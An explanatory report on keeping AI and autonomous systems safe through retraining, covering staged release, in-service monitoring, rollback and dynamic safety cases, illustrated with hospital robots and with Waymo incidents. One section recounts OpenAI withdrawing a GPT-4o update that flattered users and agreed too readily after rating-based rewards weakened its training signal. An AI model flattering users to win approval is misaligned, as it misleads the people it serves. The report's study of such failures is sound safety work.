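These error rates hold only if the test encounters are new to the developers. Feng and colleagues test each model only on data that arrive after the developer has proposed it. If the robot manufacturer used one set of 2,450 encounters all year, its engineers would gradually fit the detector to that set, even if they never trained on it, because they would keep the changes that raised the score, including some that raised it by luck. An engineer who prepares 20 candidate detectors, all at the 1.5% limit, and submits whichever scores best could have up to a 64% chance of passing a test meant to pass such a detector only 5% of the time.

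A separate team should therefore hold the test images and tell the developers as little as possible beyond whether the detector passed. But an engineer whose detector has failed needs to know what went wrong, so the team could release the images it failed on for training and replace them with newly labelled ones.

Replacing the test set can also make the test harder or easier. If the original detector now misses 1.4% of people in a set full of winter coats, a new detector that misses 1.3% is an improvement, although it would fail against the fixed figure of 1%. The manufacturer should therefore keep a working copy of the original and run both detectors on the same encounters to see whether the update did harm. If the miss rate rises for both detectors, the corridors have become more dangerous and the 1% in the safety case is out of date.

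Some old cases should stay in the set permanently, so that the test can catch catastrophic forgetting.

### Simulation and staged release

Simulation can test a system in dangerous situations that nobody would arrange in a real corridor, such as a child running out from behind a bed. It can also cover far more distance than road testing. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 for every mile it had driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues treat failure-free simulation as a reason for more confidence before road testing begins, but only to the extent that the simulator can be trusted. If a simulator draws every wheelchair with high, visible wheels, running it more times will not reveal that the system fails to recognise other kinds.

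Recorded images avoid that problem for the detector because the people in them are real, but they can't show how people would respond to a changed robot. If the new detector makes the robot brake later, a porter may swerve to avoid it, and recordings of the old robot won't include that reaction. The manufacturer can find out how people respond only by letting some robots drive with the update.

Staged release keeps harm small by limiting a new system's early exposure and extending it as safe operation builds confidence, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes basing each extension on a conservative lower bound on the chance of avoiding failure over a limited future period. The manufacturer therefore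 needs to justify driving one week at a time, which is more realistic than proving the final injury rate in advance.

The hospital could install a new detector on ten robots for a week, then on 50 for another week, and on all 200 for the remaining 16 days of the month:

| Stage | Robot-hours | Injuries expected if the update causes one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for 7 days | 700 | 0.7 |
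| 50 robots for 7 days | 3,500 | 3.5 |
| 200 robots for 16 days | 32,000 | 32 |

An update as bad as the one in the last column would probably be detected before the final stage, after injuring a few people. Releasing it to the whole fleet at once would lead to about 14 injuries in the first week. The choice of robots matters because testing an update on ten that work only at night would provide very little evidence of its safety on the rehabilitation ward.

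If nobody is hurt in the whole month, the 36,200 hours support a claim of fewer than one injury per 12,000 hours. This is about eight times weaker than the target, and by then the next detector is due. Quarterly releases would give each version more time in use but leave known faults in place for longer. Near misses and emergency stops are more frequent than injuries, so they give an earlier sign of trouble, and the manufacturer could set limits on them for each stage. It should be careful with trends, though, because six months of falling emergency stops would not show that the seventh update is an improvement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that extrapolating the rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars is useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

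### What online learning leaves untested

Testing before release requires a version that the manufacturer can hold back until the test is over, which online learning does not provide. If a robot works ten hours a day and its corridor speeds change daily, each set of speeds gets only ten hours of use. Ten hours without an injury support only the claim that injuries happen less than about once every three hours, which is far too weak to show that the robot is safe.

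The manufacturer can still test the parts that do not change, such as the brakes and the monitor. It can also test the learning rule by simulating a month of driving many times and checking which speeds the robot learns. The zero-failure calculation applies again, with months in place of hours. After 300 simulated months without a dangerous set of speeds, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of months produce one. The fleet drives for 2,400 robot-months a year, so a 1% rate would still mean 24 cases a year of a robot learning dangerous speeds. To claim fewer than one case a year with the same confidence, the manufacturer needs 7,200 simulated months without one.

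Those simulations are useful evidence only if they resemble real months, including months with a closed ward, worn brakes or a visitor who clears the same junction every evening. Nobody can list all such months in advance, which is why the robots were allowed to learn on site. If the corridors change slowly enough, the manufacturer can more simply have each robot record the speeds it would otherwise adopt, test them centrally, and send back only those that pass. The robots would adapt a few days later, but they would use only tested speeds.

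## Monitoring in service and withdrawing a bad update

A detector that passes its release test can still fail in use, because the corridors change or because the test lacked the kind of person it misses. The manufacturer of the hospital robots therefore has to keep measuring after release, whatever the law requires, and has to be able to take an update back. Some signs of trouble arrive at once, while others have to wait until somebody has checked what happened:

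| Signal | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Images unlike the training data | Within a second | The detector may handle them perfectly well |
| The detector's confidence | Within a second | A detector can be confident and wrong |
| Overrides by the safety monitor | Within a second | Many have harmless causes, such as a parked bed |
| Missed people | Days or weeks later, once somebody has labelled the images | Labelling is expensive, so the sample is small |
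| Injuries | When staff report them | They are too rare to reveal a change within a month |

The robots can come closer to counting misses immediately by comparing two sensors. If the monitor's separate distance sensor finds something solid ahead and the detector has reported nobody, the robot can save the images for a person to check. Most will show beds and trolleys, but some may show people the detector missed. The manufacturer also needs labels for a random sample of encounters, because it can't calculate a miss rate from these saved images alone.

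### Unusual inputs and unsafe outputs

A common method of out-of-distribution detection uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild the kinds of image in its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. A simpler method treats a low probability for a classifier's top answer as a warning.

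These methods detect some kinds of change better than others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review written at York, distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images has to work at night. In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. If the hospital decided that its robots must treat an occupied bed as a person, for example, the images of beds would not change, so a detector that examined only the images would not detect the shift.

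A model can also fail on familiar inputs when nothing has shifted. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs as an example. A car built for Europe may misread a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its makers planned for. It may misread a rare European sign because the training data contained few examples. It may also misread a sign that was in the training data because the training procedure failed to learn it, in which case monitoring the input gives little warning. Conversely, a robot may correctly detect a nurse dressed as a dinosaur for a children's party even if its training data contained nothing similar.

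Better algorithms have not removed this ambiguity. In an experiment described by Hodge and colleagues, Humblot-Renaux and others tested 20 out-of-distribution methods on models trained with unreliable labels. The methods performed clearly worse than with clean labels, and many could not separate familiar images that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar ones, so an engineer who received an alarm would not know which problem to look for.

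Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target for the detector before development begins, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection. Suppose the hospital robots' detector flags 95% of unusual encounters and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If 200 of the month's 100,000 encounters are unusual, it flags 190 of them, along with 4,990 ordinary ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. If the robots stopped at every flag, the fleet would make about 170 stops a day. A more practical approach would be for robots to slow down briefly at each flag and for the manufacturer to investigate when flags become more common in one place.

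### The US Navy's rotated digits

Goodman and colleagues, who built the US Navy monitor that relies on confidence scores, published an early experiment on this in 2023. They trained a classifier on 80 small images of handwritten digits, each rotated by up to 10 degrees, and tested it on 1,000 images. It got 100% right when the digits were rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% when they were rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. A yes-or-no flag for images outside the training range would have treated both test sets alike, although the classifier did badly only on the second. The autoencoder's error was more informative because it tended to grow with the rotation.

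They also tested whether retraining could keep up with the change. They started with digits rotated by up to 20 degrees and rotated the incoming images a further 10 degrees at each step. Retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, which they describe as slower, retraining that quickly replaced old data kept the classifier useful well beyond its original range. The monitor raised an alarm for the versions that were failing.

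The result is plausible but limited evidence for how it is often summarised, that retraining copes with slow change but not fast change. It is plausible partly because the system learned from its own confident answers, which can go wrong before retraining catches up. The evidence is limited because rotated digits are much simpler than a ship's deck, each set of trials was run only three times, and the "slow" trials moved by 5 to 20 degrees a step, which overlaps with the "fast" ones.

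Newer methods make it easier to look for weaknesses before they affect a system in service. Dream-Box, which Hodge and colleagues review, uses an image generator to draw unusual objects for training an out-of-distribution detector. Engineers can look at the pictures and see what kinds of object the detector fails to recognise as unusual. Another method combines evidence from successive moments, which suits a moving robot better than judging each image alone. Neither method measures how many people the robots fail to detect, so the manufacturer still needs labels for that.

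### Counting misses with a cumulative sum

Once labels arrive, the manufacturer has to decide when a run of misses is more than bad luck. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard test for this. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes after each labelled encounter:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ)

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know if the miss rate has risen from 1% to 2%. The weight w is the logarithm of how much likelier the latest result is at the higher rate than at the lower one:

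- after a miss, w = ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693
- after a successful detection, w = ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold, h. The score cannot fall below zero, so a good month cannot lower it far enough to hide a bad week that follows.

About 68 successful detections cancel the effect of one miss on the score. At a miss rate of 1%, misses are about 100 encounters apart, so the score keeps falling back towards zero. At 2%, they are about 50 apart, and each miss and the 49 detections around it add a net total of about 0.196 to the score. The score then reaches the alarm threshold of 11.5 after about 59 misses, or roughly 2,900 labelled encounters.

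The threshold of 11.5 comes from a general guarantee that false alarms will be at least e^h encounters apart on average, which here is about 100,000. The guarantee is very cautious, since a closer approximation for these weights puts the average gap near 40 million encounters. A threshold of about 5.5 would be enough for a gap of 100,000, and it would detect the rise after about 1,200 encounters instead of 2,900. The manufacturer should therefore calculate or simulate the false-alarm rate for its own figures instead of relying on the guarantee.

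The cost of that delay depends on how many encounters people label. The fleet meets about 3,300 people a day, so a rise from 1% to 2% means about 33 additional misses a day:

| Encounters labelled per day | Delay with threshold 11.5 | Additional misses | Delay with threshold 5.5 | Additional misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 days | 970 | 12 days | 400 |
| 500 | 6 days | 190 | 2.4 days | 80 |
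| All | 0.9 days | 29 | 0.4 days | 12 |

Most of these misses would not injure anybody, because the monitor would brake or the person would step aside. But with 100 labels a day and the higher threshold, the alarm would go off just as the next detector was due. If the labels came back a week late, the fleet would miss about 230 more people during that week.

A CUSUM is good at detecting the change its designers chose. With these weights, the score tends to fall whenever the miss rate is below about 1.4%, so a lasting rise to 1.3% could go unnoticed for a very long time. The manufacturer could run a second CUSUM with weights for a smaller rise, but the second CUSUM would need more labels.

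Missed wheelchair users need their own count, because they hardly affect the overall score. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in their miss rate from 1% to 4%, with a threshold of 5.5, would need about 200 labelled encounters with wheelchair users to do so. The fleet has only about that many in a month of night work, so the manufacturer would have to find and label nearly all of them. Engineers call such a count a safety performance indicator when they tie it to a claim in the safety case.

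### From alarm to investigation

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it and already knows what to do. For the hospital robots, the procedure could be:

1. **Alarm.** The system sends the latest counts and recordings to a named person who can restrict the fleet without asking the sales team.
2. **Restriction.** The robots slow to 0.5 m/s, at which they can stop in less than 0.3 m, and stay off the rehabilitation ward.
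3. **Rollback.** The manufacturer reinstalls the last version that passed all its release tests.
4. **Investigation.** Engineers find the cause, check whether the bad data has reached other models, and add the failure to the permanent tests before they release a replacement.

Restriction comes before rollback because it is quick and doesn't require anyone to know the cause. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, restricted its cars in 2026 after finding that they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Before it had a permanent fix, it tightened the limits on the weather the cars could operate in and updated their maps. All the affected cars had the interim update by 20 April, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The recall covered up to 3,791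 vehicles.

Rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. If the old and new detectors both miss 2% of people on the latest recordings, reinstalling the old one will not help, and the robots should stay restricted until a new version is ready.

### When the old version no longer fits

An old version of one component may not work with the rest of the system if other parts have changed since it was last used. Suppose the new detector reports the distance and direction of each person, and engineers have updated the speed controller to use both. The old detector reports only distance, so the manufacturer would have to restore the old controller too. It should return to a complete combination that it has tested, because the old version of one part may never have run with the current version of another.

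Maps cause a similar problem. If the hospital has opened a ward since the last release, the old software may have no map of it or be unable to read the new one. The old software's safety evidence also predates the ward, so the "last assured version" is assured only for the building without it. The robots could keep out of the new ward, but nurses there who now depend on deliveries would need another way to get supplies.

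Porters may also have adapted. If they have grown used to robots stopping one and a half metres away, a return to three metres could surprise a porter pushing a bed behind a robot. Staff therefore need to hear about rollbacks as well as updates.

Online learning adds another difficulty, because each robot learned its corridor speeds while the new detector was running. Restoring the old detector would leave those speeds in place, and nobody would have tested the combination. The manufacturer could save every robot's learned speeds at each release and restore them along with the detector. Otherwise it could return all the robots to their factory speeds, which are slower but supported by test evidence. Practising a rollback on a few robots before each release would reveal most of these problems in time to fix them.

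### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained and tested the update before release, so this was a failure of periodic retraining, not online learning. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of individual users made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

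OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that failed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it relied partly on user ratings, and the model had been trained partly to earn good ratings. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results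 from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Monitoring revealed the problem soon after the update was released. OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which was ready to use. The rollback still took about 24 hours, roughly as long as the release, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

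The temporary change in instructions served the same purpose as restriction in the robots' procedure. A staged release could have reduced the harm further, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But a small group of users had already tried the update and rated it well, so a longer trial would have helped only if OpenAI had measured something other than ratings. OpenAI has since committed to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when ratings are good.

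### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A software release also introduced a fault in Waymo's cars, which were not learning online. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until children have finished getting on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too early.

The cause was an interaction between old and new software. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this led some cars to classify themselves as blocking a stopped bus, so they drove on to clear its path. The old feature had not caused this behaviour before.

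The company released the software widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its report does not mention returning to the earlier release. It also does not name the tests that the August software had passed, so it is unclear which should have caught the fault.

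Evidence also came from outside Waymo's own monitoring. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing cars, and these supplied independent labels of the kind that a robot's own records lack. On 20 November the school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo, reporting 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) reports that five of them happened after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had said that updates were in place. Some of these cars may not yet have received the fix, since the rollout took until 17 November. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

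The district asked Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours on school days, during the morning and afternoon bus runs, until the company could show that its fixes worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed the fixes were sufficient. Later events suggest that the district's caution was justified. There was an argument for continuing, because some passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses, but the restriction would have been temporary.

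The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another violation on 19 December, more than a month after the last car received the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by late January. Waymo's safety chief said at the time that its cars were safely handling thousands of encounters with school buses a week nationwide. At that scale, a few violations would hardly change an overall average, so the company needed a separate count for stopped buses.

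At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary and come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's fix had dealt with cars that moved off because their software classed them as being in the way, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a person.

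On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified across all locations happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and few school buses run in the summer. Comparing the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped buses before and after the fix would give much better evidence.

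## Keeping the safety case true as the system changes

Any update, restriction or rollback can make the written safety case out of date, and somebody then has to check which of its claims still hold. Many authorities require this work. In ASEMS's *Safety Cases* (2023), Britain's Ministry of Defence tells its delivery teams to maintain their safety cases throughout a system's life. British railway regulations from 1994 told operators to revise theirs "whenever it is appropriate". Such rules give engineers little help in finding what a change has affected.

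After discussing the problem with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, two York computer scientists, Tim Kelly and John McDermid, developed a method for keeping safety cases true as systems change. The engineers' safety cases were long documents in which the links between claims were hard to see, and the writers had left out many assumptions because they took them for granted.

### Tracing a change through the argument

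Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, argument and context, which includes the assumptions and operating limits within which a claim holds. They draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of diagram in which arrows connect each claim to its context and to the smaller claims and evidence that support it. Engineers then deal with a change in five steps:

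1. They recognise that something has happened that could make the safety case wrong.
2. They find the item in the diagram that the change affects directly, and put a cross through it.
3. They follow the arrows to find everything else the change might affect.
4. They decide how to repair the argument.
5. They make the repair from the highest damaged claim downwards, restating each claim until it matches the evidence again.

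The first step can be the hardest, because some changes do not alter the design. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer in a train cab that warns the driver about passing a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers will act on the warning. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the argument fails even though the equipment has not changed.

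In the third step, a problem with a piece of evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. A problem with context spreads further, because smaller claims inherit the context of the claims above them. Opening a new hospital ward could therefore affect more of the robots' safety case than a faulty test report would. The method deliberately flags everything that might be affected. An engineer then decides which items really are affected, and should write down why any of the others can be left alone.

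Kelly and McDermid discuss a nuclear reactor's control system that had to respond within five seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. In their scenario, engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the five-second claim by a wide margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, but it would be better to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, they would have to update the worst-case figure but not the five-second claim. Kelly and McDermid recommend building safety cases with such margins and with independent sources of evidence for the same claim.

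### One retraining of the person detector

Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital robots has fixed the problem with wheelchair users. The next detector passes its release test, missing 0.8% of people overall and 1.1% of wheelchair users. It is a larger network than the old one, and it stops the robot one and a half metres from a person instead of three. The engineers might record the effects like this:

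| Item in the safety case | How the change reaches it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release test report | It describes the old detector | Replace it with the new results |
| Claim that the detector misses under 1.5% of every tested group | It relies on the report | Keep it, because the new results support it |
| Assumption that porters expect robots to stop three metres away | The new detector makes it false | Brief the porters and watch them on one ward |
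| Braking tests | They support the same top claim | Keep them, and record that the brakes and speeds are unchanged |
| Timing tests of the safety monitor | No arrow connects them to the detector | None, because nobody looks |

The last row shows the dangerous case. If the detector and the monitor share a computer, the larger network could slow the monitor from ten checks a second to five. At 2 m/s, the monitor triggers braking when an obstacle is within 2.8 m, which allows for only 0.2 m of travel between checks. At five checks a second, the robot travels 0.4 m between checks, so it could be 2.4 m from an obstacle before the monitor reacts. That is 0.2 m too close to stop, and the robot would hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

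Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a diagram of the argument shows only some of a system's dependencies. The manufacturer would also need a record of which parts share computers, sensors and power supplies, and would have to check it before using the diagram.

The repair would be harder if the new detector missed 2% of wheelchair users. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the requirement could be weakened or the context narrowed, and whether more evidence would help. The manufacturer could raise the 1.5% limit, keep the robots off the rehabilitation ward, or try to show that the separate distance sensor still stops them in front of wheelchair users. Raising the limit takes the least work, which is a good reason to require approval from whoever accepted the original risk. A repair can also undermine evidence elsewhere in the safety case, so the engineers have to trace its effects too.

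### York's guidance for components and whole systems

The tracing method works only on a clearly written safety case. York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) helps developers write one for a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the larger system. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a standard argument pattern with their own evidence.

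AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) that finishes before release. Whenever developers update the component, they must repeat the deployment stage, which includes checking that the hardware suits the model and testing the model inside the complete system. This could expose the slow monitor. A retrained detector also has new data and new weights, so it makes sense for its manufacturer to repeat the data, training and verification stages too. The guidance fits the monthly detector quite well, but it was not written for corridor speeds that change while a robot is driving.

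*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. A manufacturer that retrained the system every month would have 408 pieces to check each year. Many would stay the same from one month to the next, but someone would have to confirm this.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out York's guidance for a whole autonomous system in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Developers start by defining where the system will operate, then identify the dangerous situations it could meet there and specify how it should behave in them. They must also show that the system stays safe if it leaves those surroundings, for example if a hospital robot enters a ward that is missing from its map.

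The top claim in a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". However, the guidance covers only the work developers do before deployment, and the version York issued in July 2026 still leaves managing safety during operation to other processes. The guidance also deals with one autonomous system at a time, so a manufacturer whose robots share what they learn would need additional arguments about the fleet.

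SACE takes the definition of acceptable risk as an input and leaves ethical questions to separate guidance. York's BIG argument joins the ethical argument to the system and component arguments. Retraining a component can affect all three arguments. If a retrained detector misses more wheelchair users, the component falls short of its requirement, the robot may become more dangerous on some wards, and the risk is less fairly shared among patients.

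### Linking the safety case to operational data

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a way to continue the work after deployment in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. They used an aviation example to argue for managing safety proactively, before an accident exposes a false assumption. A dynamic safety case connects operational data to the assumptions engineers made at design time, so that someone revises the argument when a measurement contradicts an assumption. In the hospital, if the detector began to miss more wheelchair users, the manufacturer could reconsider its claim about the detector as soon as the labels arrived, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

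*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes software that does part of this for the self-taxiing aircraft that Asaadi and colleagues had studied. The software works both during and between missions. Engineers attach a condition to a piece of evidence, such as that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. If the condition fails, the software changes the colour of that evidence in the diagram and passes the effect up to the claims it supports. Green means high confidence, orange means uncertainty, and red means little or no confidence.

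The engineers have to choose when red items turn the claim above them red. Under the strict rule, one red item is enough. Under a more permissive rule, the claim turns red only if none of its supporting items is green. Suppose the argument that the robots are safe needs all three of the detector, the brakes and the porters' training. If only the detector fails, the strict rule turns the safety claim red and the permissive rule doesn't, so the strict rule is the right one here. The permissive rule makes more sense when any one item would be enough to support the claim.

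Other researchers have tried to make such revisions more manageable. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines dynamic safety cases with modular ones, which divide the argument into connected parts to cope with systems that change often. *ACCESS* (2024) organises the engineering of a whole system around a changing assurance case. Its example is an underwater vehicle with a mathematically verified safety controller.

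### Attaching measurements to the risk model

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects measurements to a risk model so that engineers can estimate how much more dangerous the system has become, which a red claim in a diagram does not show. The model consists of a chain of events that could end in an accident, the barriers that should interrupt the chain, and the probability that each barrier works.

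Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with practical drift. People relax a safeguard to get more out of a system, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Each step seems reasonable, and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. They compare it to motorists keeping up with speeding traffic.

Their remedy is to attach safety performance indicators to the events and barriers in the model, as well as to the claims in the argument. An indicator combines a quantity with a threshold and the period, or the number of operations, over which to measure it. In their example, an aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk and could run off the side. One barrier disengages the learned vision system when it stops working properly. The calculation goes as follows:

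1. The barrier fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, so the initial estimate is that it works 75% of the time.
2. Engineers set an indicator of no more than two failures in ten taxi operations.
3. To free the runway sooner, operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts. Judged against its original requirement, the barrier now fails in four of ten operations.
4. Adding these results to the flight tests gives 30 successes in 42 attempts, or about 71%. The same ten operations raise the estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings from 5% to 6.7%.
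5. The model turns the new estimates into a new probability of running off the runway.

Denney and Pai then suppose that the operators relax the emergency braking as well:

| State of the aircraft | Expected runway overruns per 100,000 taxi operations | Compared with the approved level |
|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 | 1 |
| Vision barrier relaxed | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Emergency braking relaxed too | 24 | 15 times |

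After the first change, the risk is still in the category "low", so a manager who checked only the category would miss an increase of about half. After the second change, the risk exceeds the acceptable limit, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway. The figures are illustrative, but they are a good reason to track the ratio to the approved risk as well as the category.

The barrier's requirement has changed by step 3, but Denney and Pai insist on counting failures against the original one. The hospital manufacturer would also be tempted to count against a changed definition. If it defines a near miss as a robot stopping less than three metres from a person, the new detector will cause far more near misses. Changing the distance to one and a half metres would remove the increase from the chart. The shorter distance may be safe, but the manufacturer should have to argue for it separately.

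The method has weaknesses for a system that learns. With only ten operations, the indicator gives many false alarms. A barrier that still works 75% of the time has about a 47% chance of failing more than twice. Combining old and new results also hides sudden changes. The relaxed barrier worked in only 60% of the ten operations, but the earlier tests kept the estimate at 71%.

This would matter more after retraining. Suppose the old detector missed 100 people in 10,000 encounters, and the new one misses 20 in its first 500. The new miss rate is 4%, but the combined rate is only 1.14%. The manufacturer should therefore start a new count at each release. Denney and Pai also exclude changes that replace a barrier altogether. Their prototype uses average values and does not yet carry the uncertainty through the model.

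### What software can check and what people have to decide

Checking a number against a limit is easy to automate, as is finding evidence that refers to an old version of the software. Deciding what a failed check means is much harder. For the hospital robots, the work might divide like this:

| Claim | What software can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses under 1.5% of wheelchair users | Misses among the latest labelled encounters | Whether another safeguard makes up for a higher rate |
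| The braking tests cover every speed in use | The fastest speed any robot has learned | Whether faster driving is worth testing |
| The test report describes the installed detector | Version numbers | Whether an old result still applies |
| The hazard list is complete for this building | Whether the map has changed since the last review | Whether a new ward brings a new hazard |

Denney, Menzies and Pai set out rules for some of these decisions in their 2023 presentation. If the estimated chance of an accident rises above the target, operation should stop. If it rises but stays below the target, the operator may improve a barrier or accept the risk. Software could enforce the first rule without human approval, but the second needs someone with the authority to accept the risk.

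Under another of their rules, the design is incomplete if every threat and barrier performs at least as well as predicted but the risk of an accident has still gone up. In the hospital, the detector and brakes might meet all their targets while patients fall over trying to get out of the robots' way. Software can detect that the injury count doesn't fit the model, but somebody has to talk to the patients and add the missing hazard. Adjusting a probability wouldn't be enough, because the new hazard may need a new barrier, new tests and a different argument.

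Researchers have tried dynamic safety cases mostly on demonstrations. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, reports that practical applications were still scarce a decade after the original proposal. It covers collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, and draws on existing safety standards, indicators and digital twins (virtual models of real machines). This work is one of the closest matches to the hospital fleet because the robots are physical and people move around them.

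*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety cases may depend on what a model cannot do. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills. Training the model further or giving it better tools could make such an argument false. An indicator that counted incidents would reveal this too late, so developers would have to repeat the capability tests after either change.

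### Objections to safety cases

All this maintenance is worthwhile only if safety cases make systems safer, and there is little evidence that they do. British defence, nuclear and rail projects need a safety case before a new system can enter service. Yet Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that supporters have defended the requirement with theory and "plausible, common-sense arguments". Their criticism is more credible because all three helped to write SACE. The lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail, since serious accidents are rare and industries that require safety cases have many other safeguards, so it would be hard to measure their effect separately. But a manufacturer with a limited budget could reasonably ask whether a month spent on the safety case would prevent more injuries than a month spent on testing.

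Critics also worry about confirmation bias. The writer of a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and then looks for evidence to support it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this bias among the main complaints about safety cases, along with poor guidance on writing arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty. Updating a safety case could make the bias worse. Kelly and McDermid describe recovery as restoring the argument's support for its original claims, and an engineer facing a release deadline will be inclined to find that support.

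Before each release, an engineer from outside the team could try to write the best case that the new detector is unsafe. This would make the bias less harmful, provided the engineer can delay the release. Denney and Pai mention earlier work that uses such counterarguments to decide what to monitor. In the hospital, one counterargument would be that the larger network slows down the safety monitor, and the team could answer it by measuring the number of checks per second.

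A third objection comes from the traditional view that an approved argument should rarely change. As Denney, Menzies and Pai summarise this view, if experience forces engineers to revise an argument, it was invalid to begin with. One reply, found in Kelly and McDermid's work, is that the first safety case has to predict how a system and its operators will behave, so some revision is almost inevitable once people can observe them.

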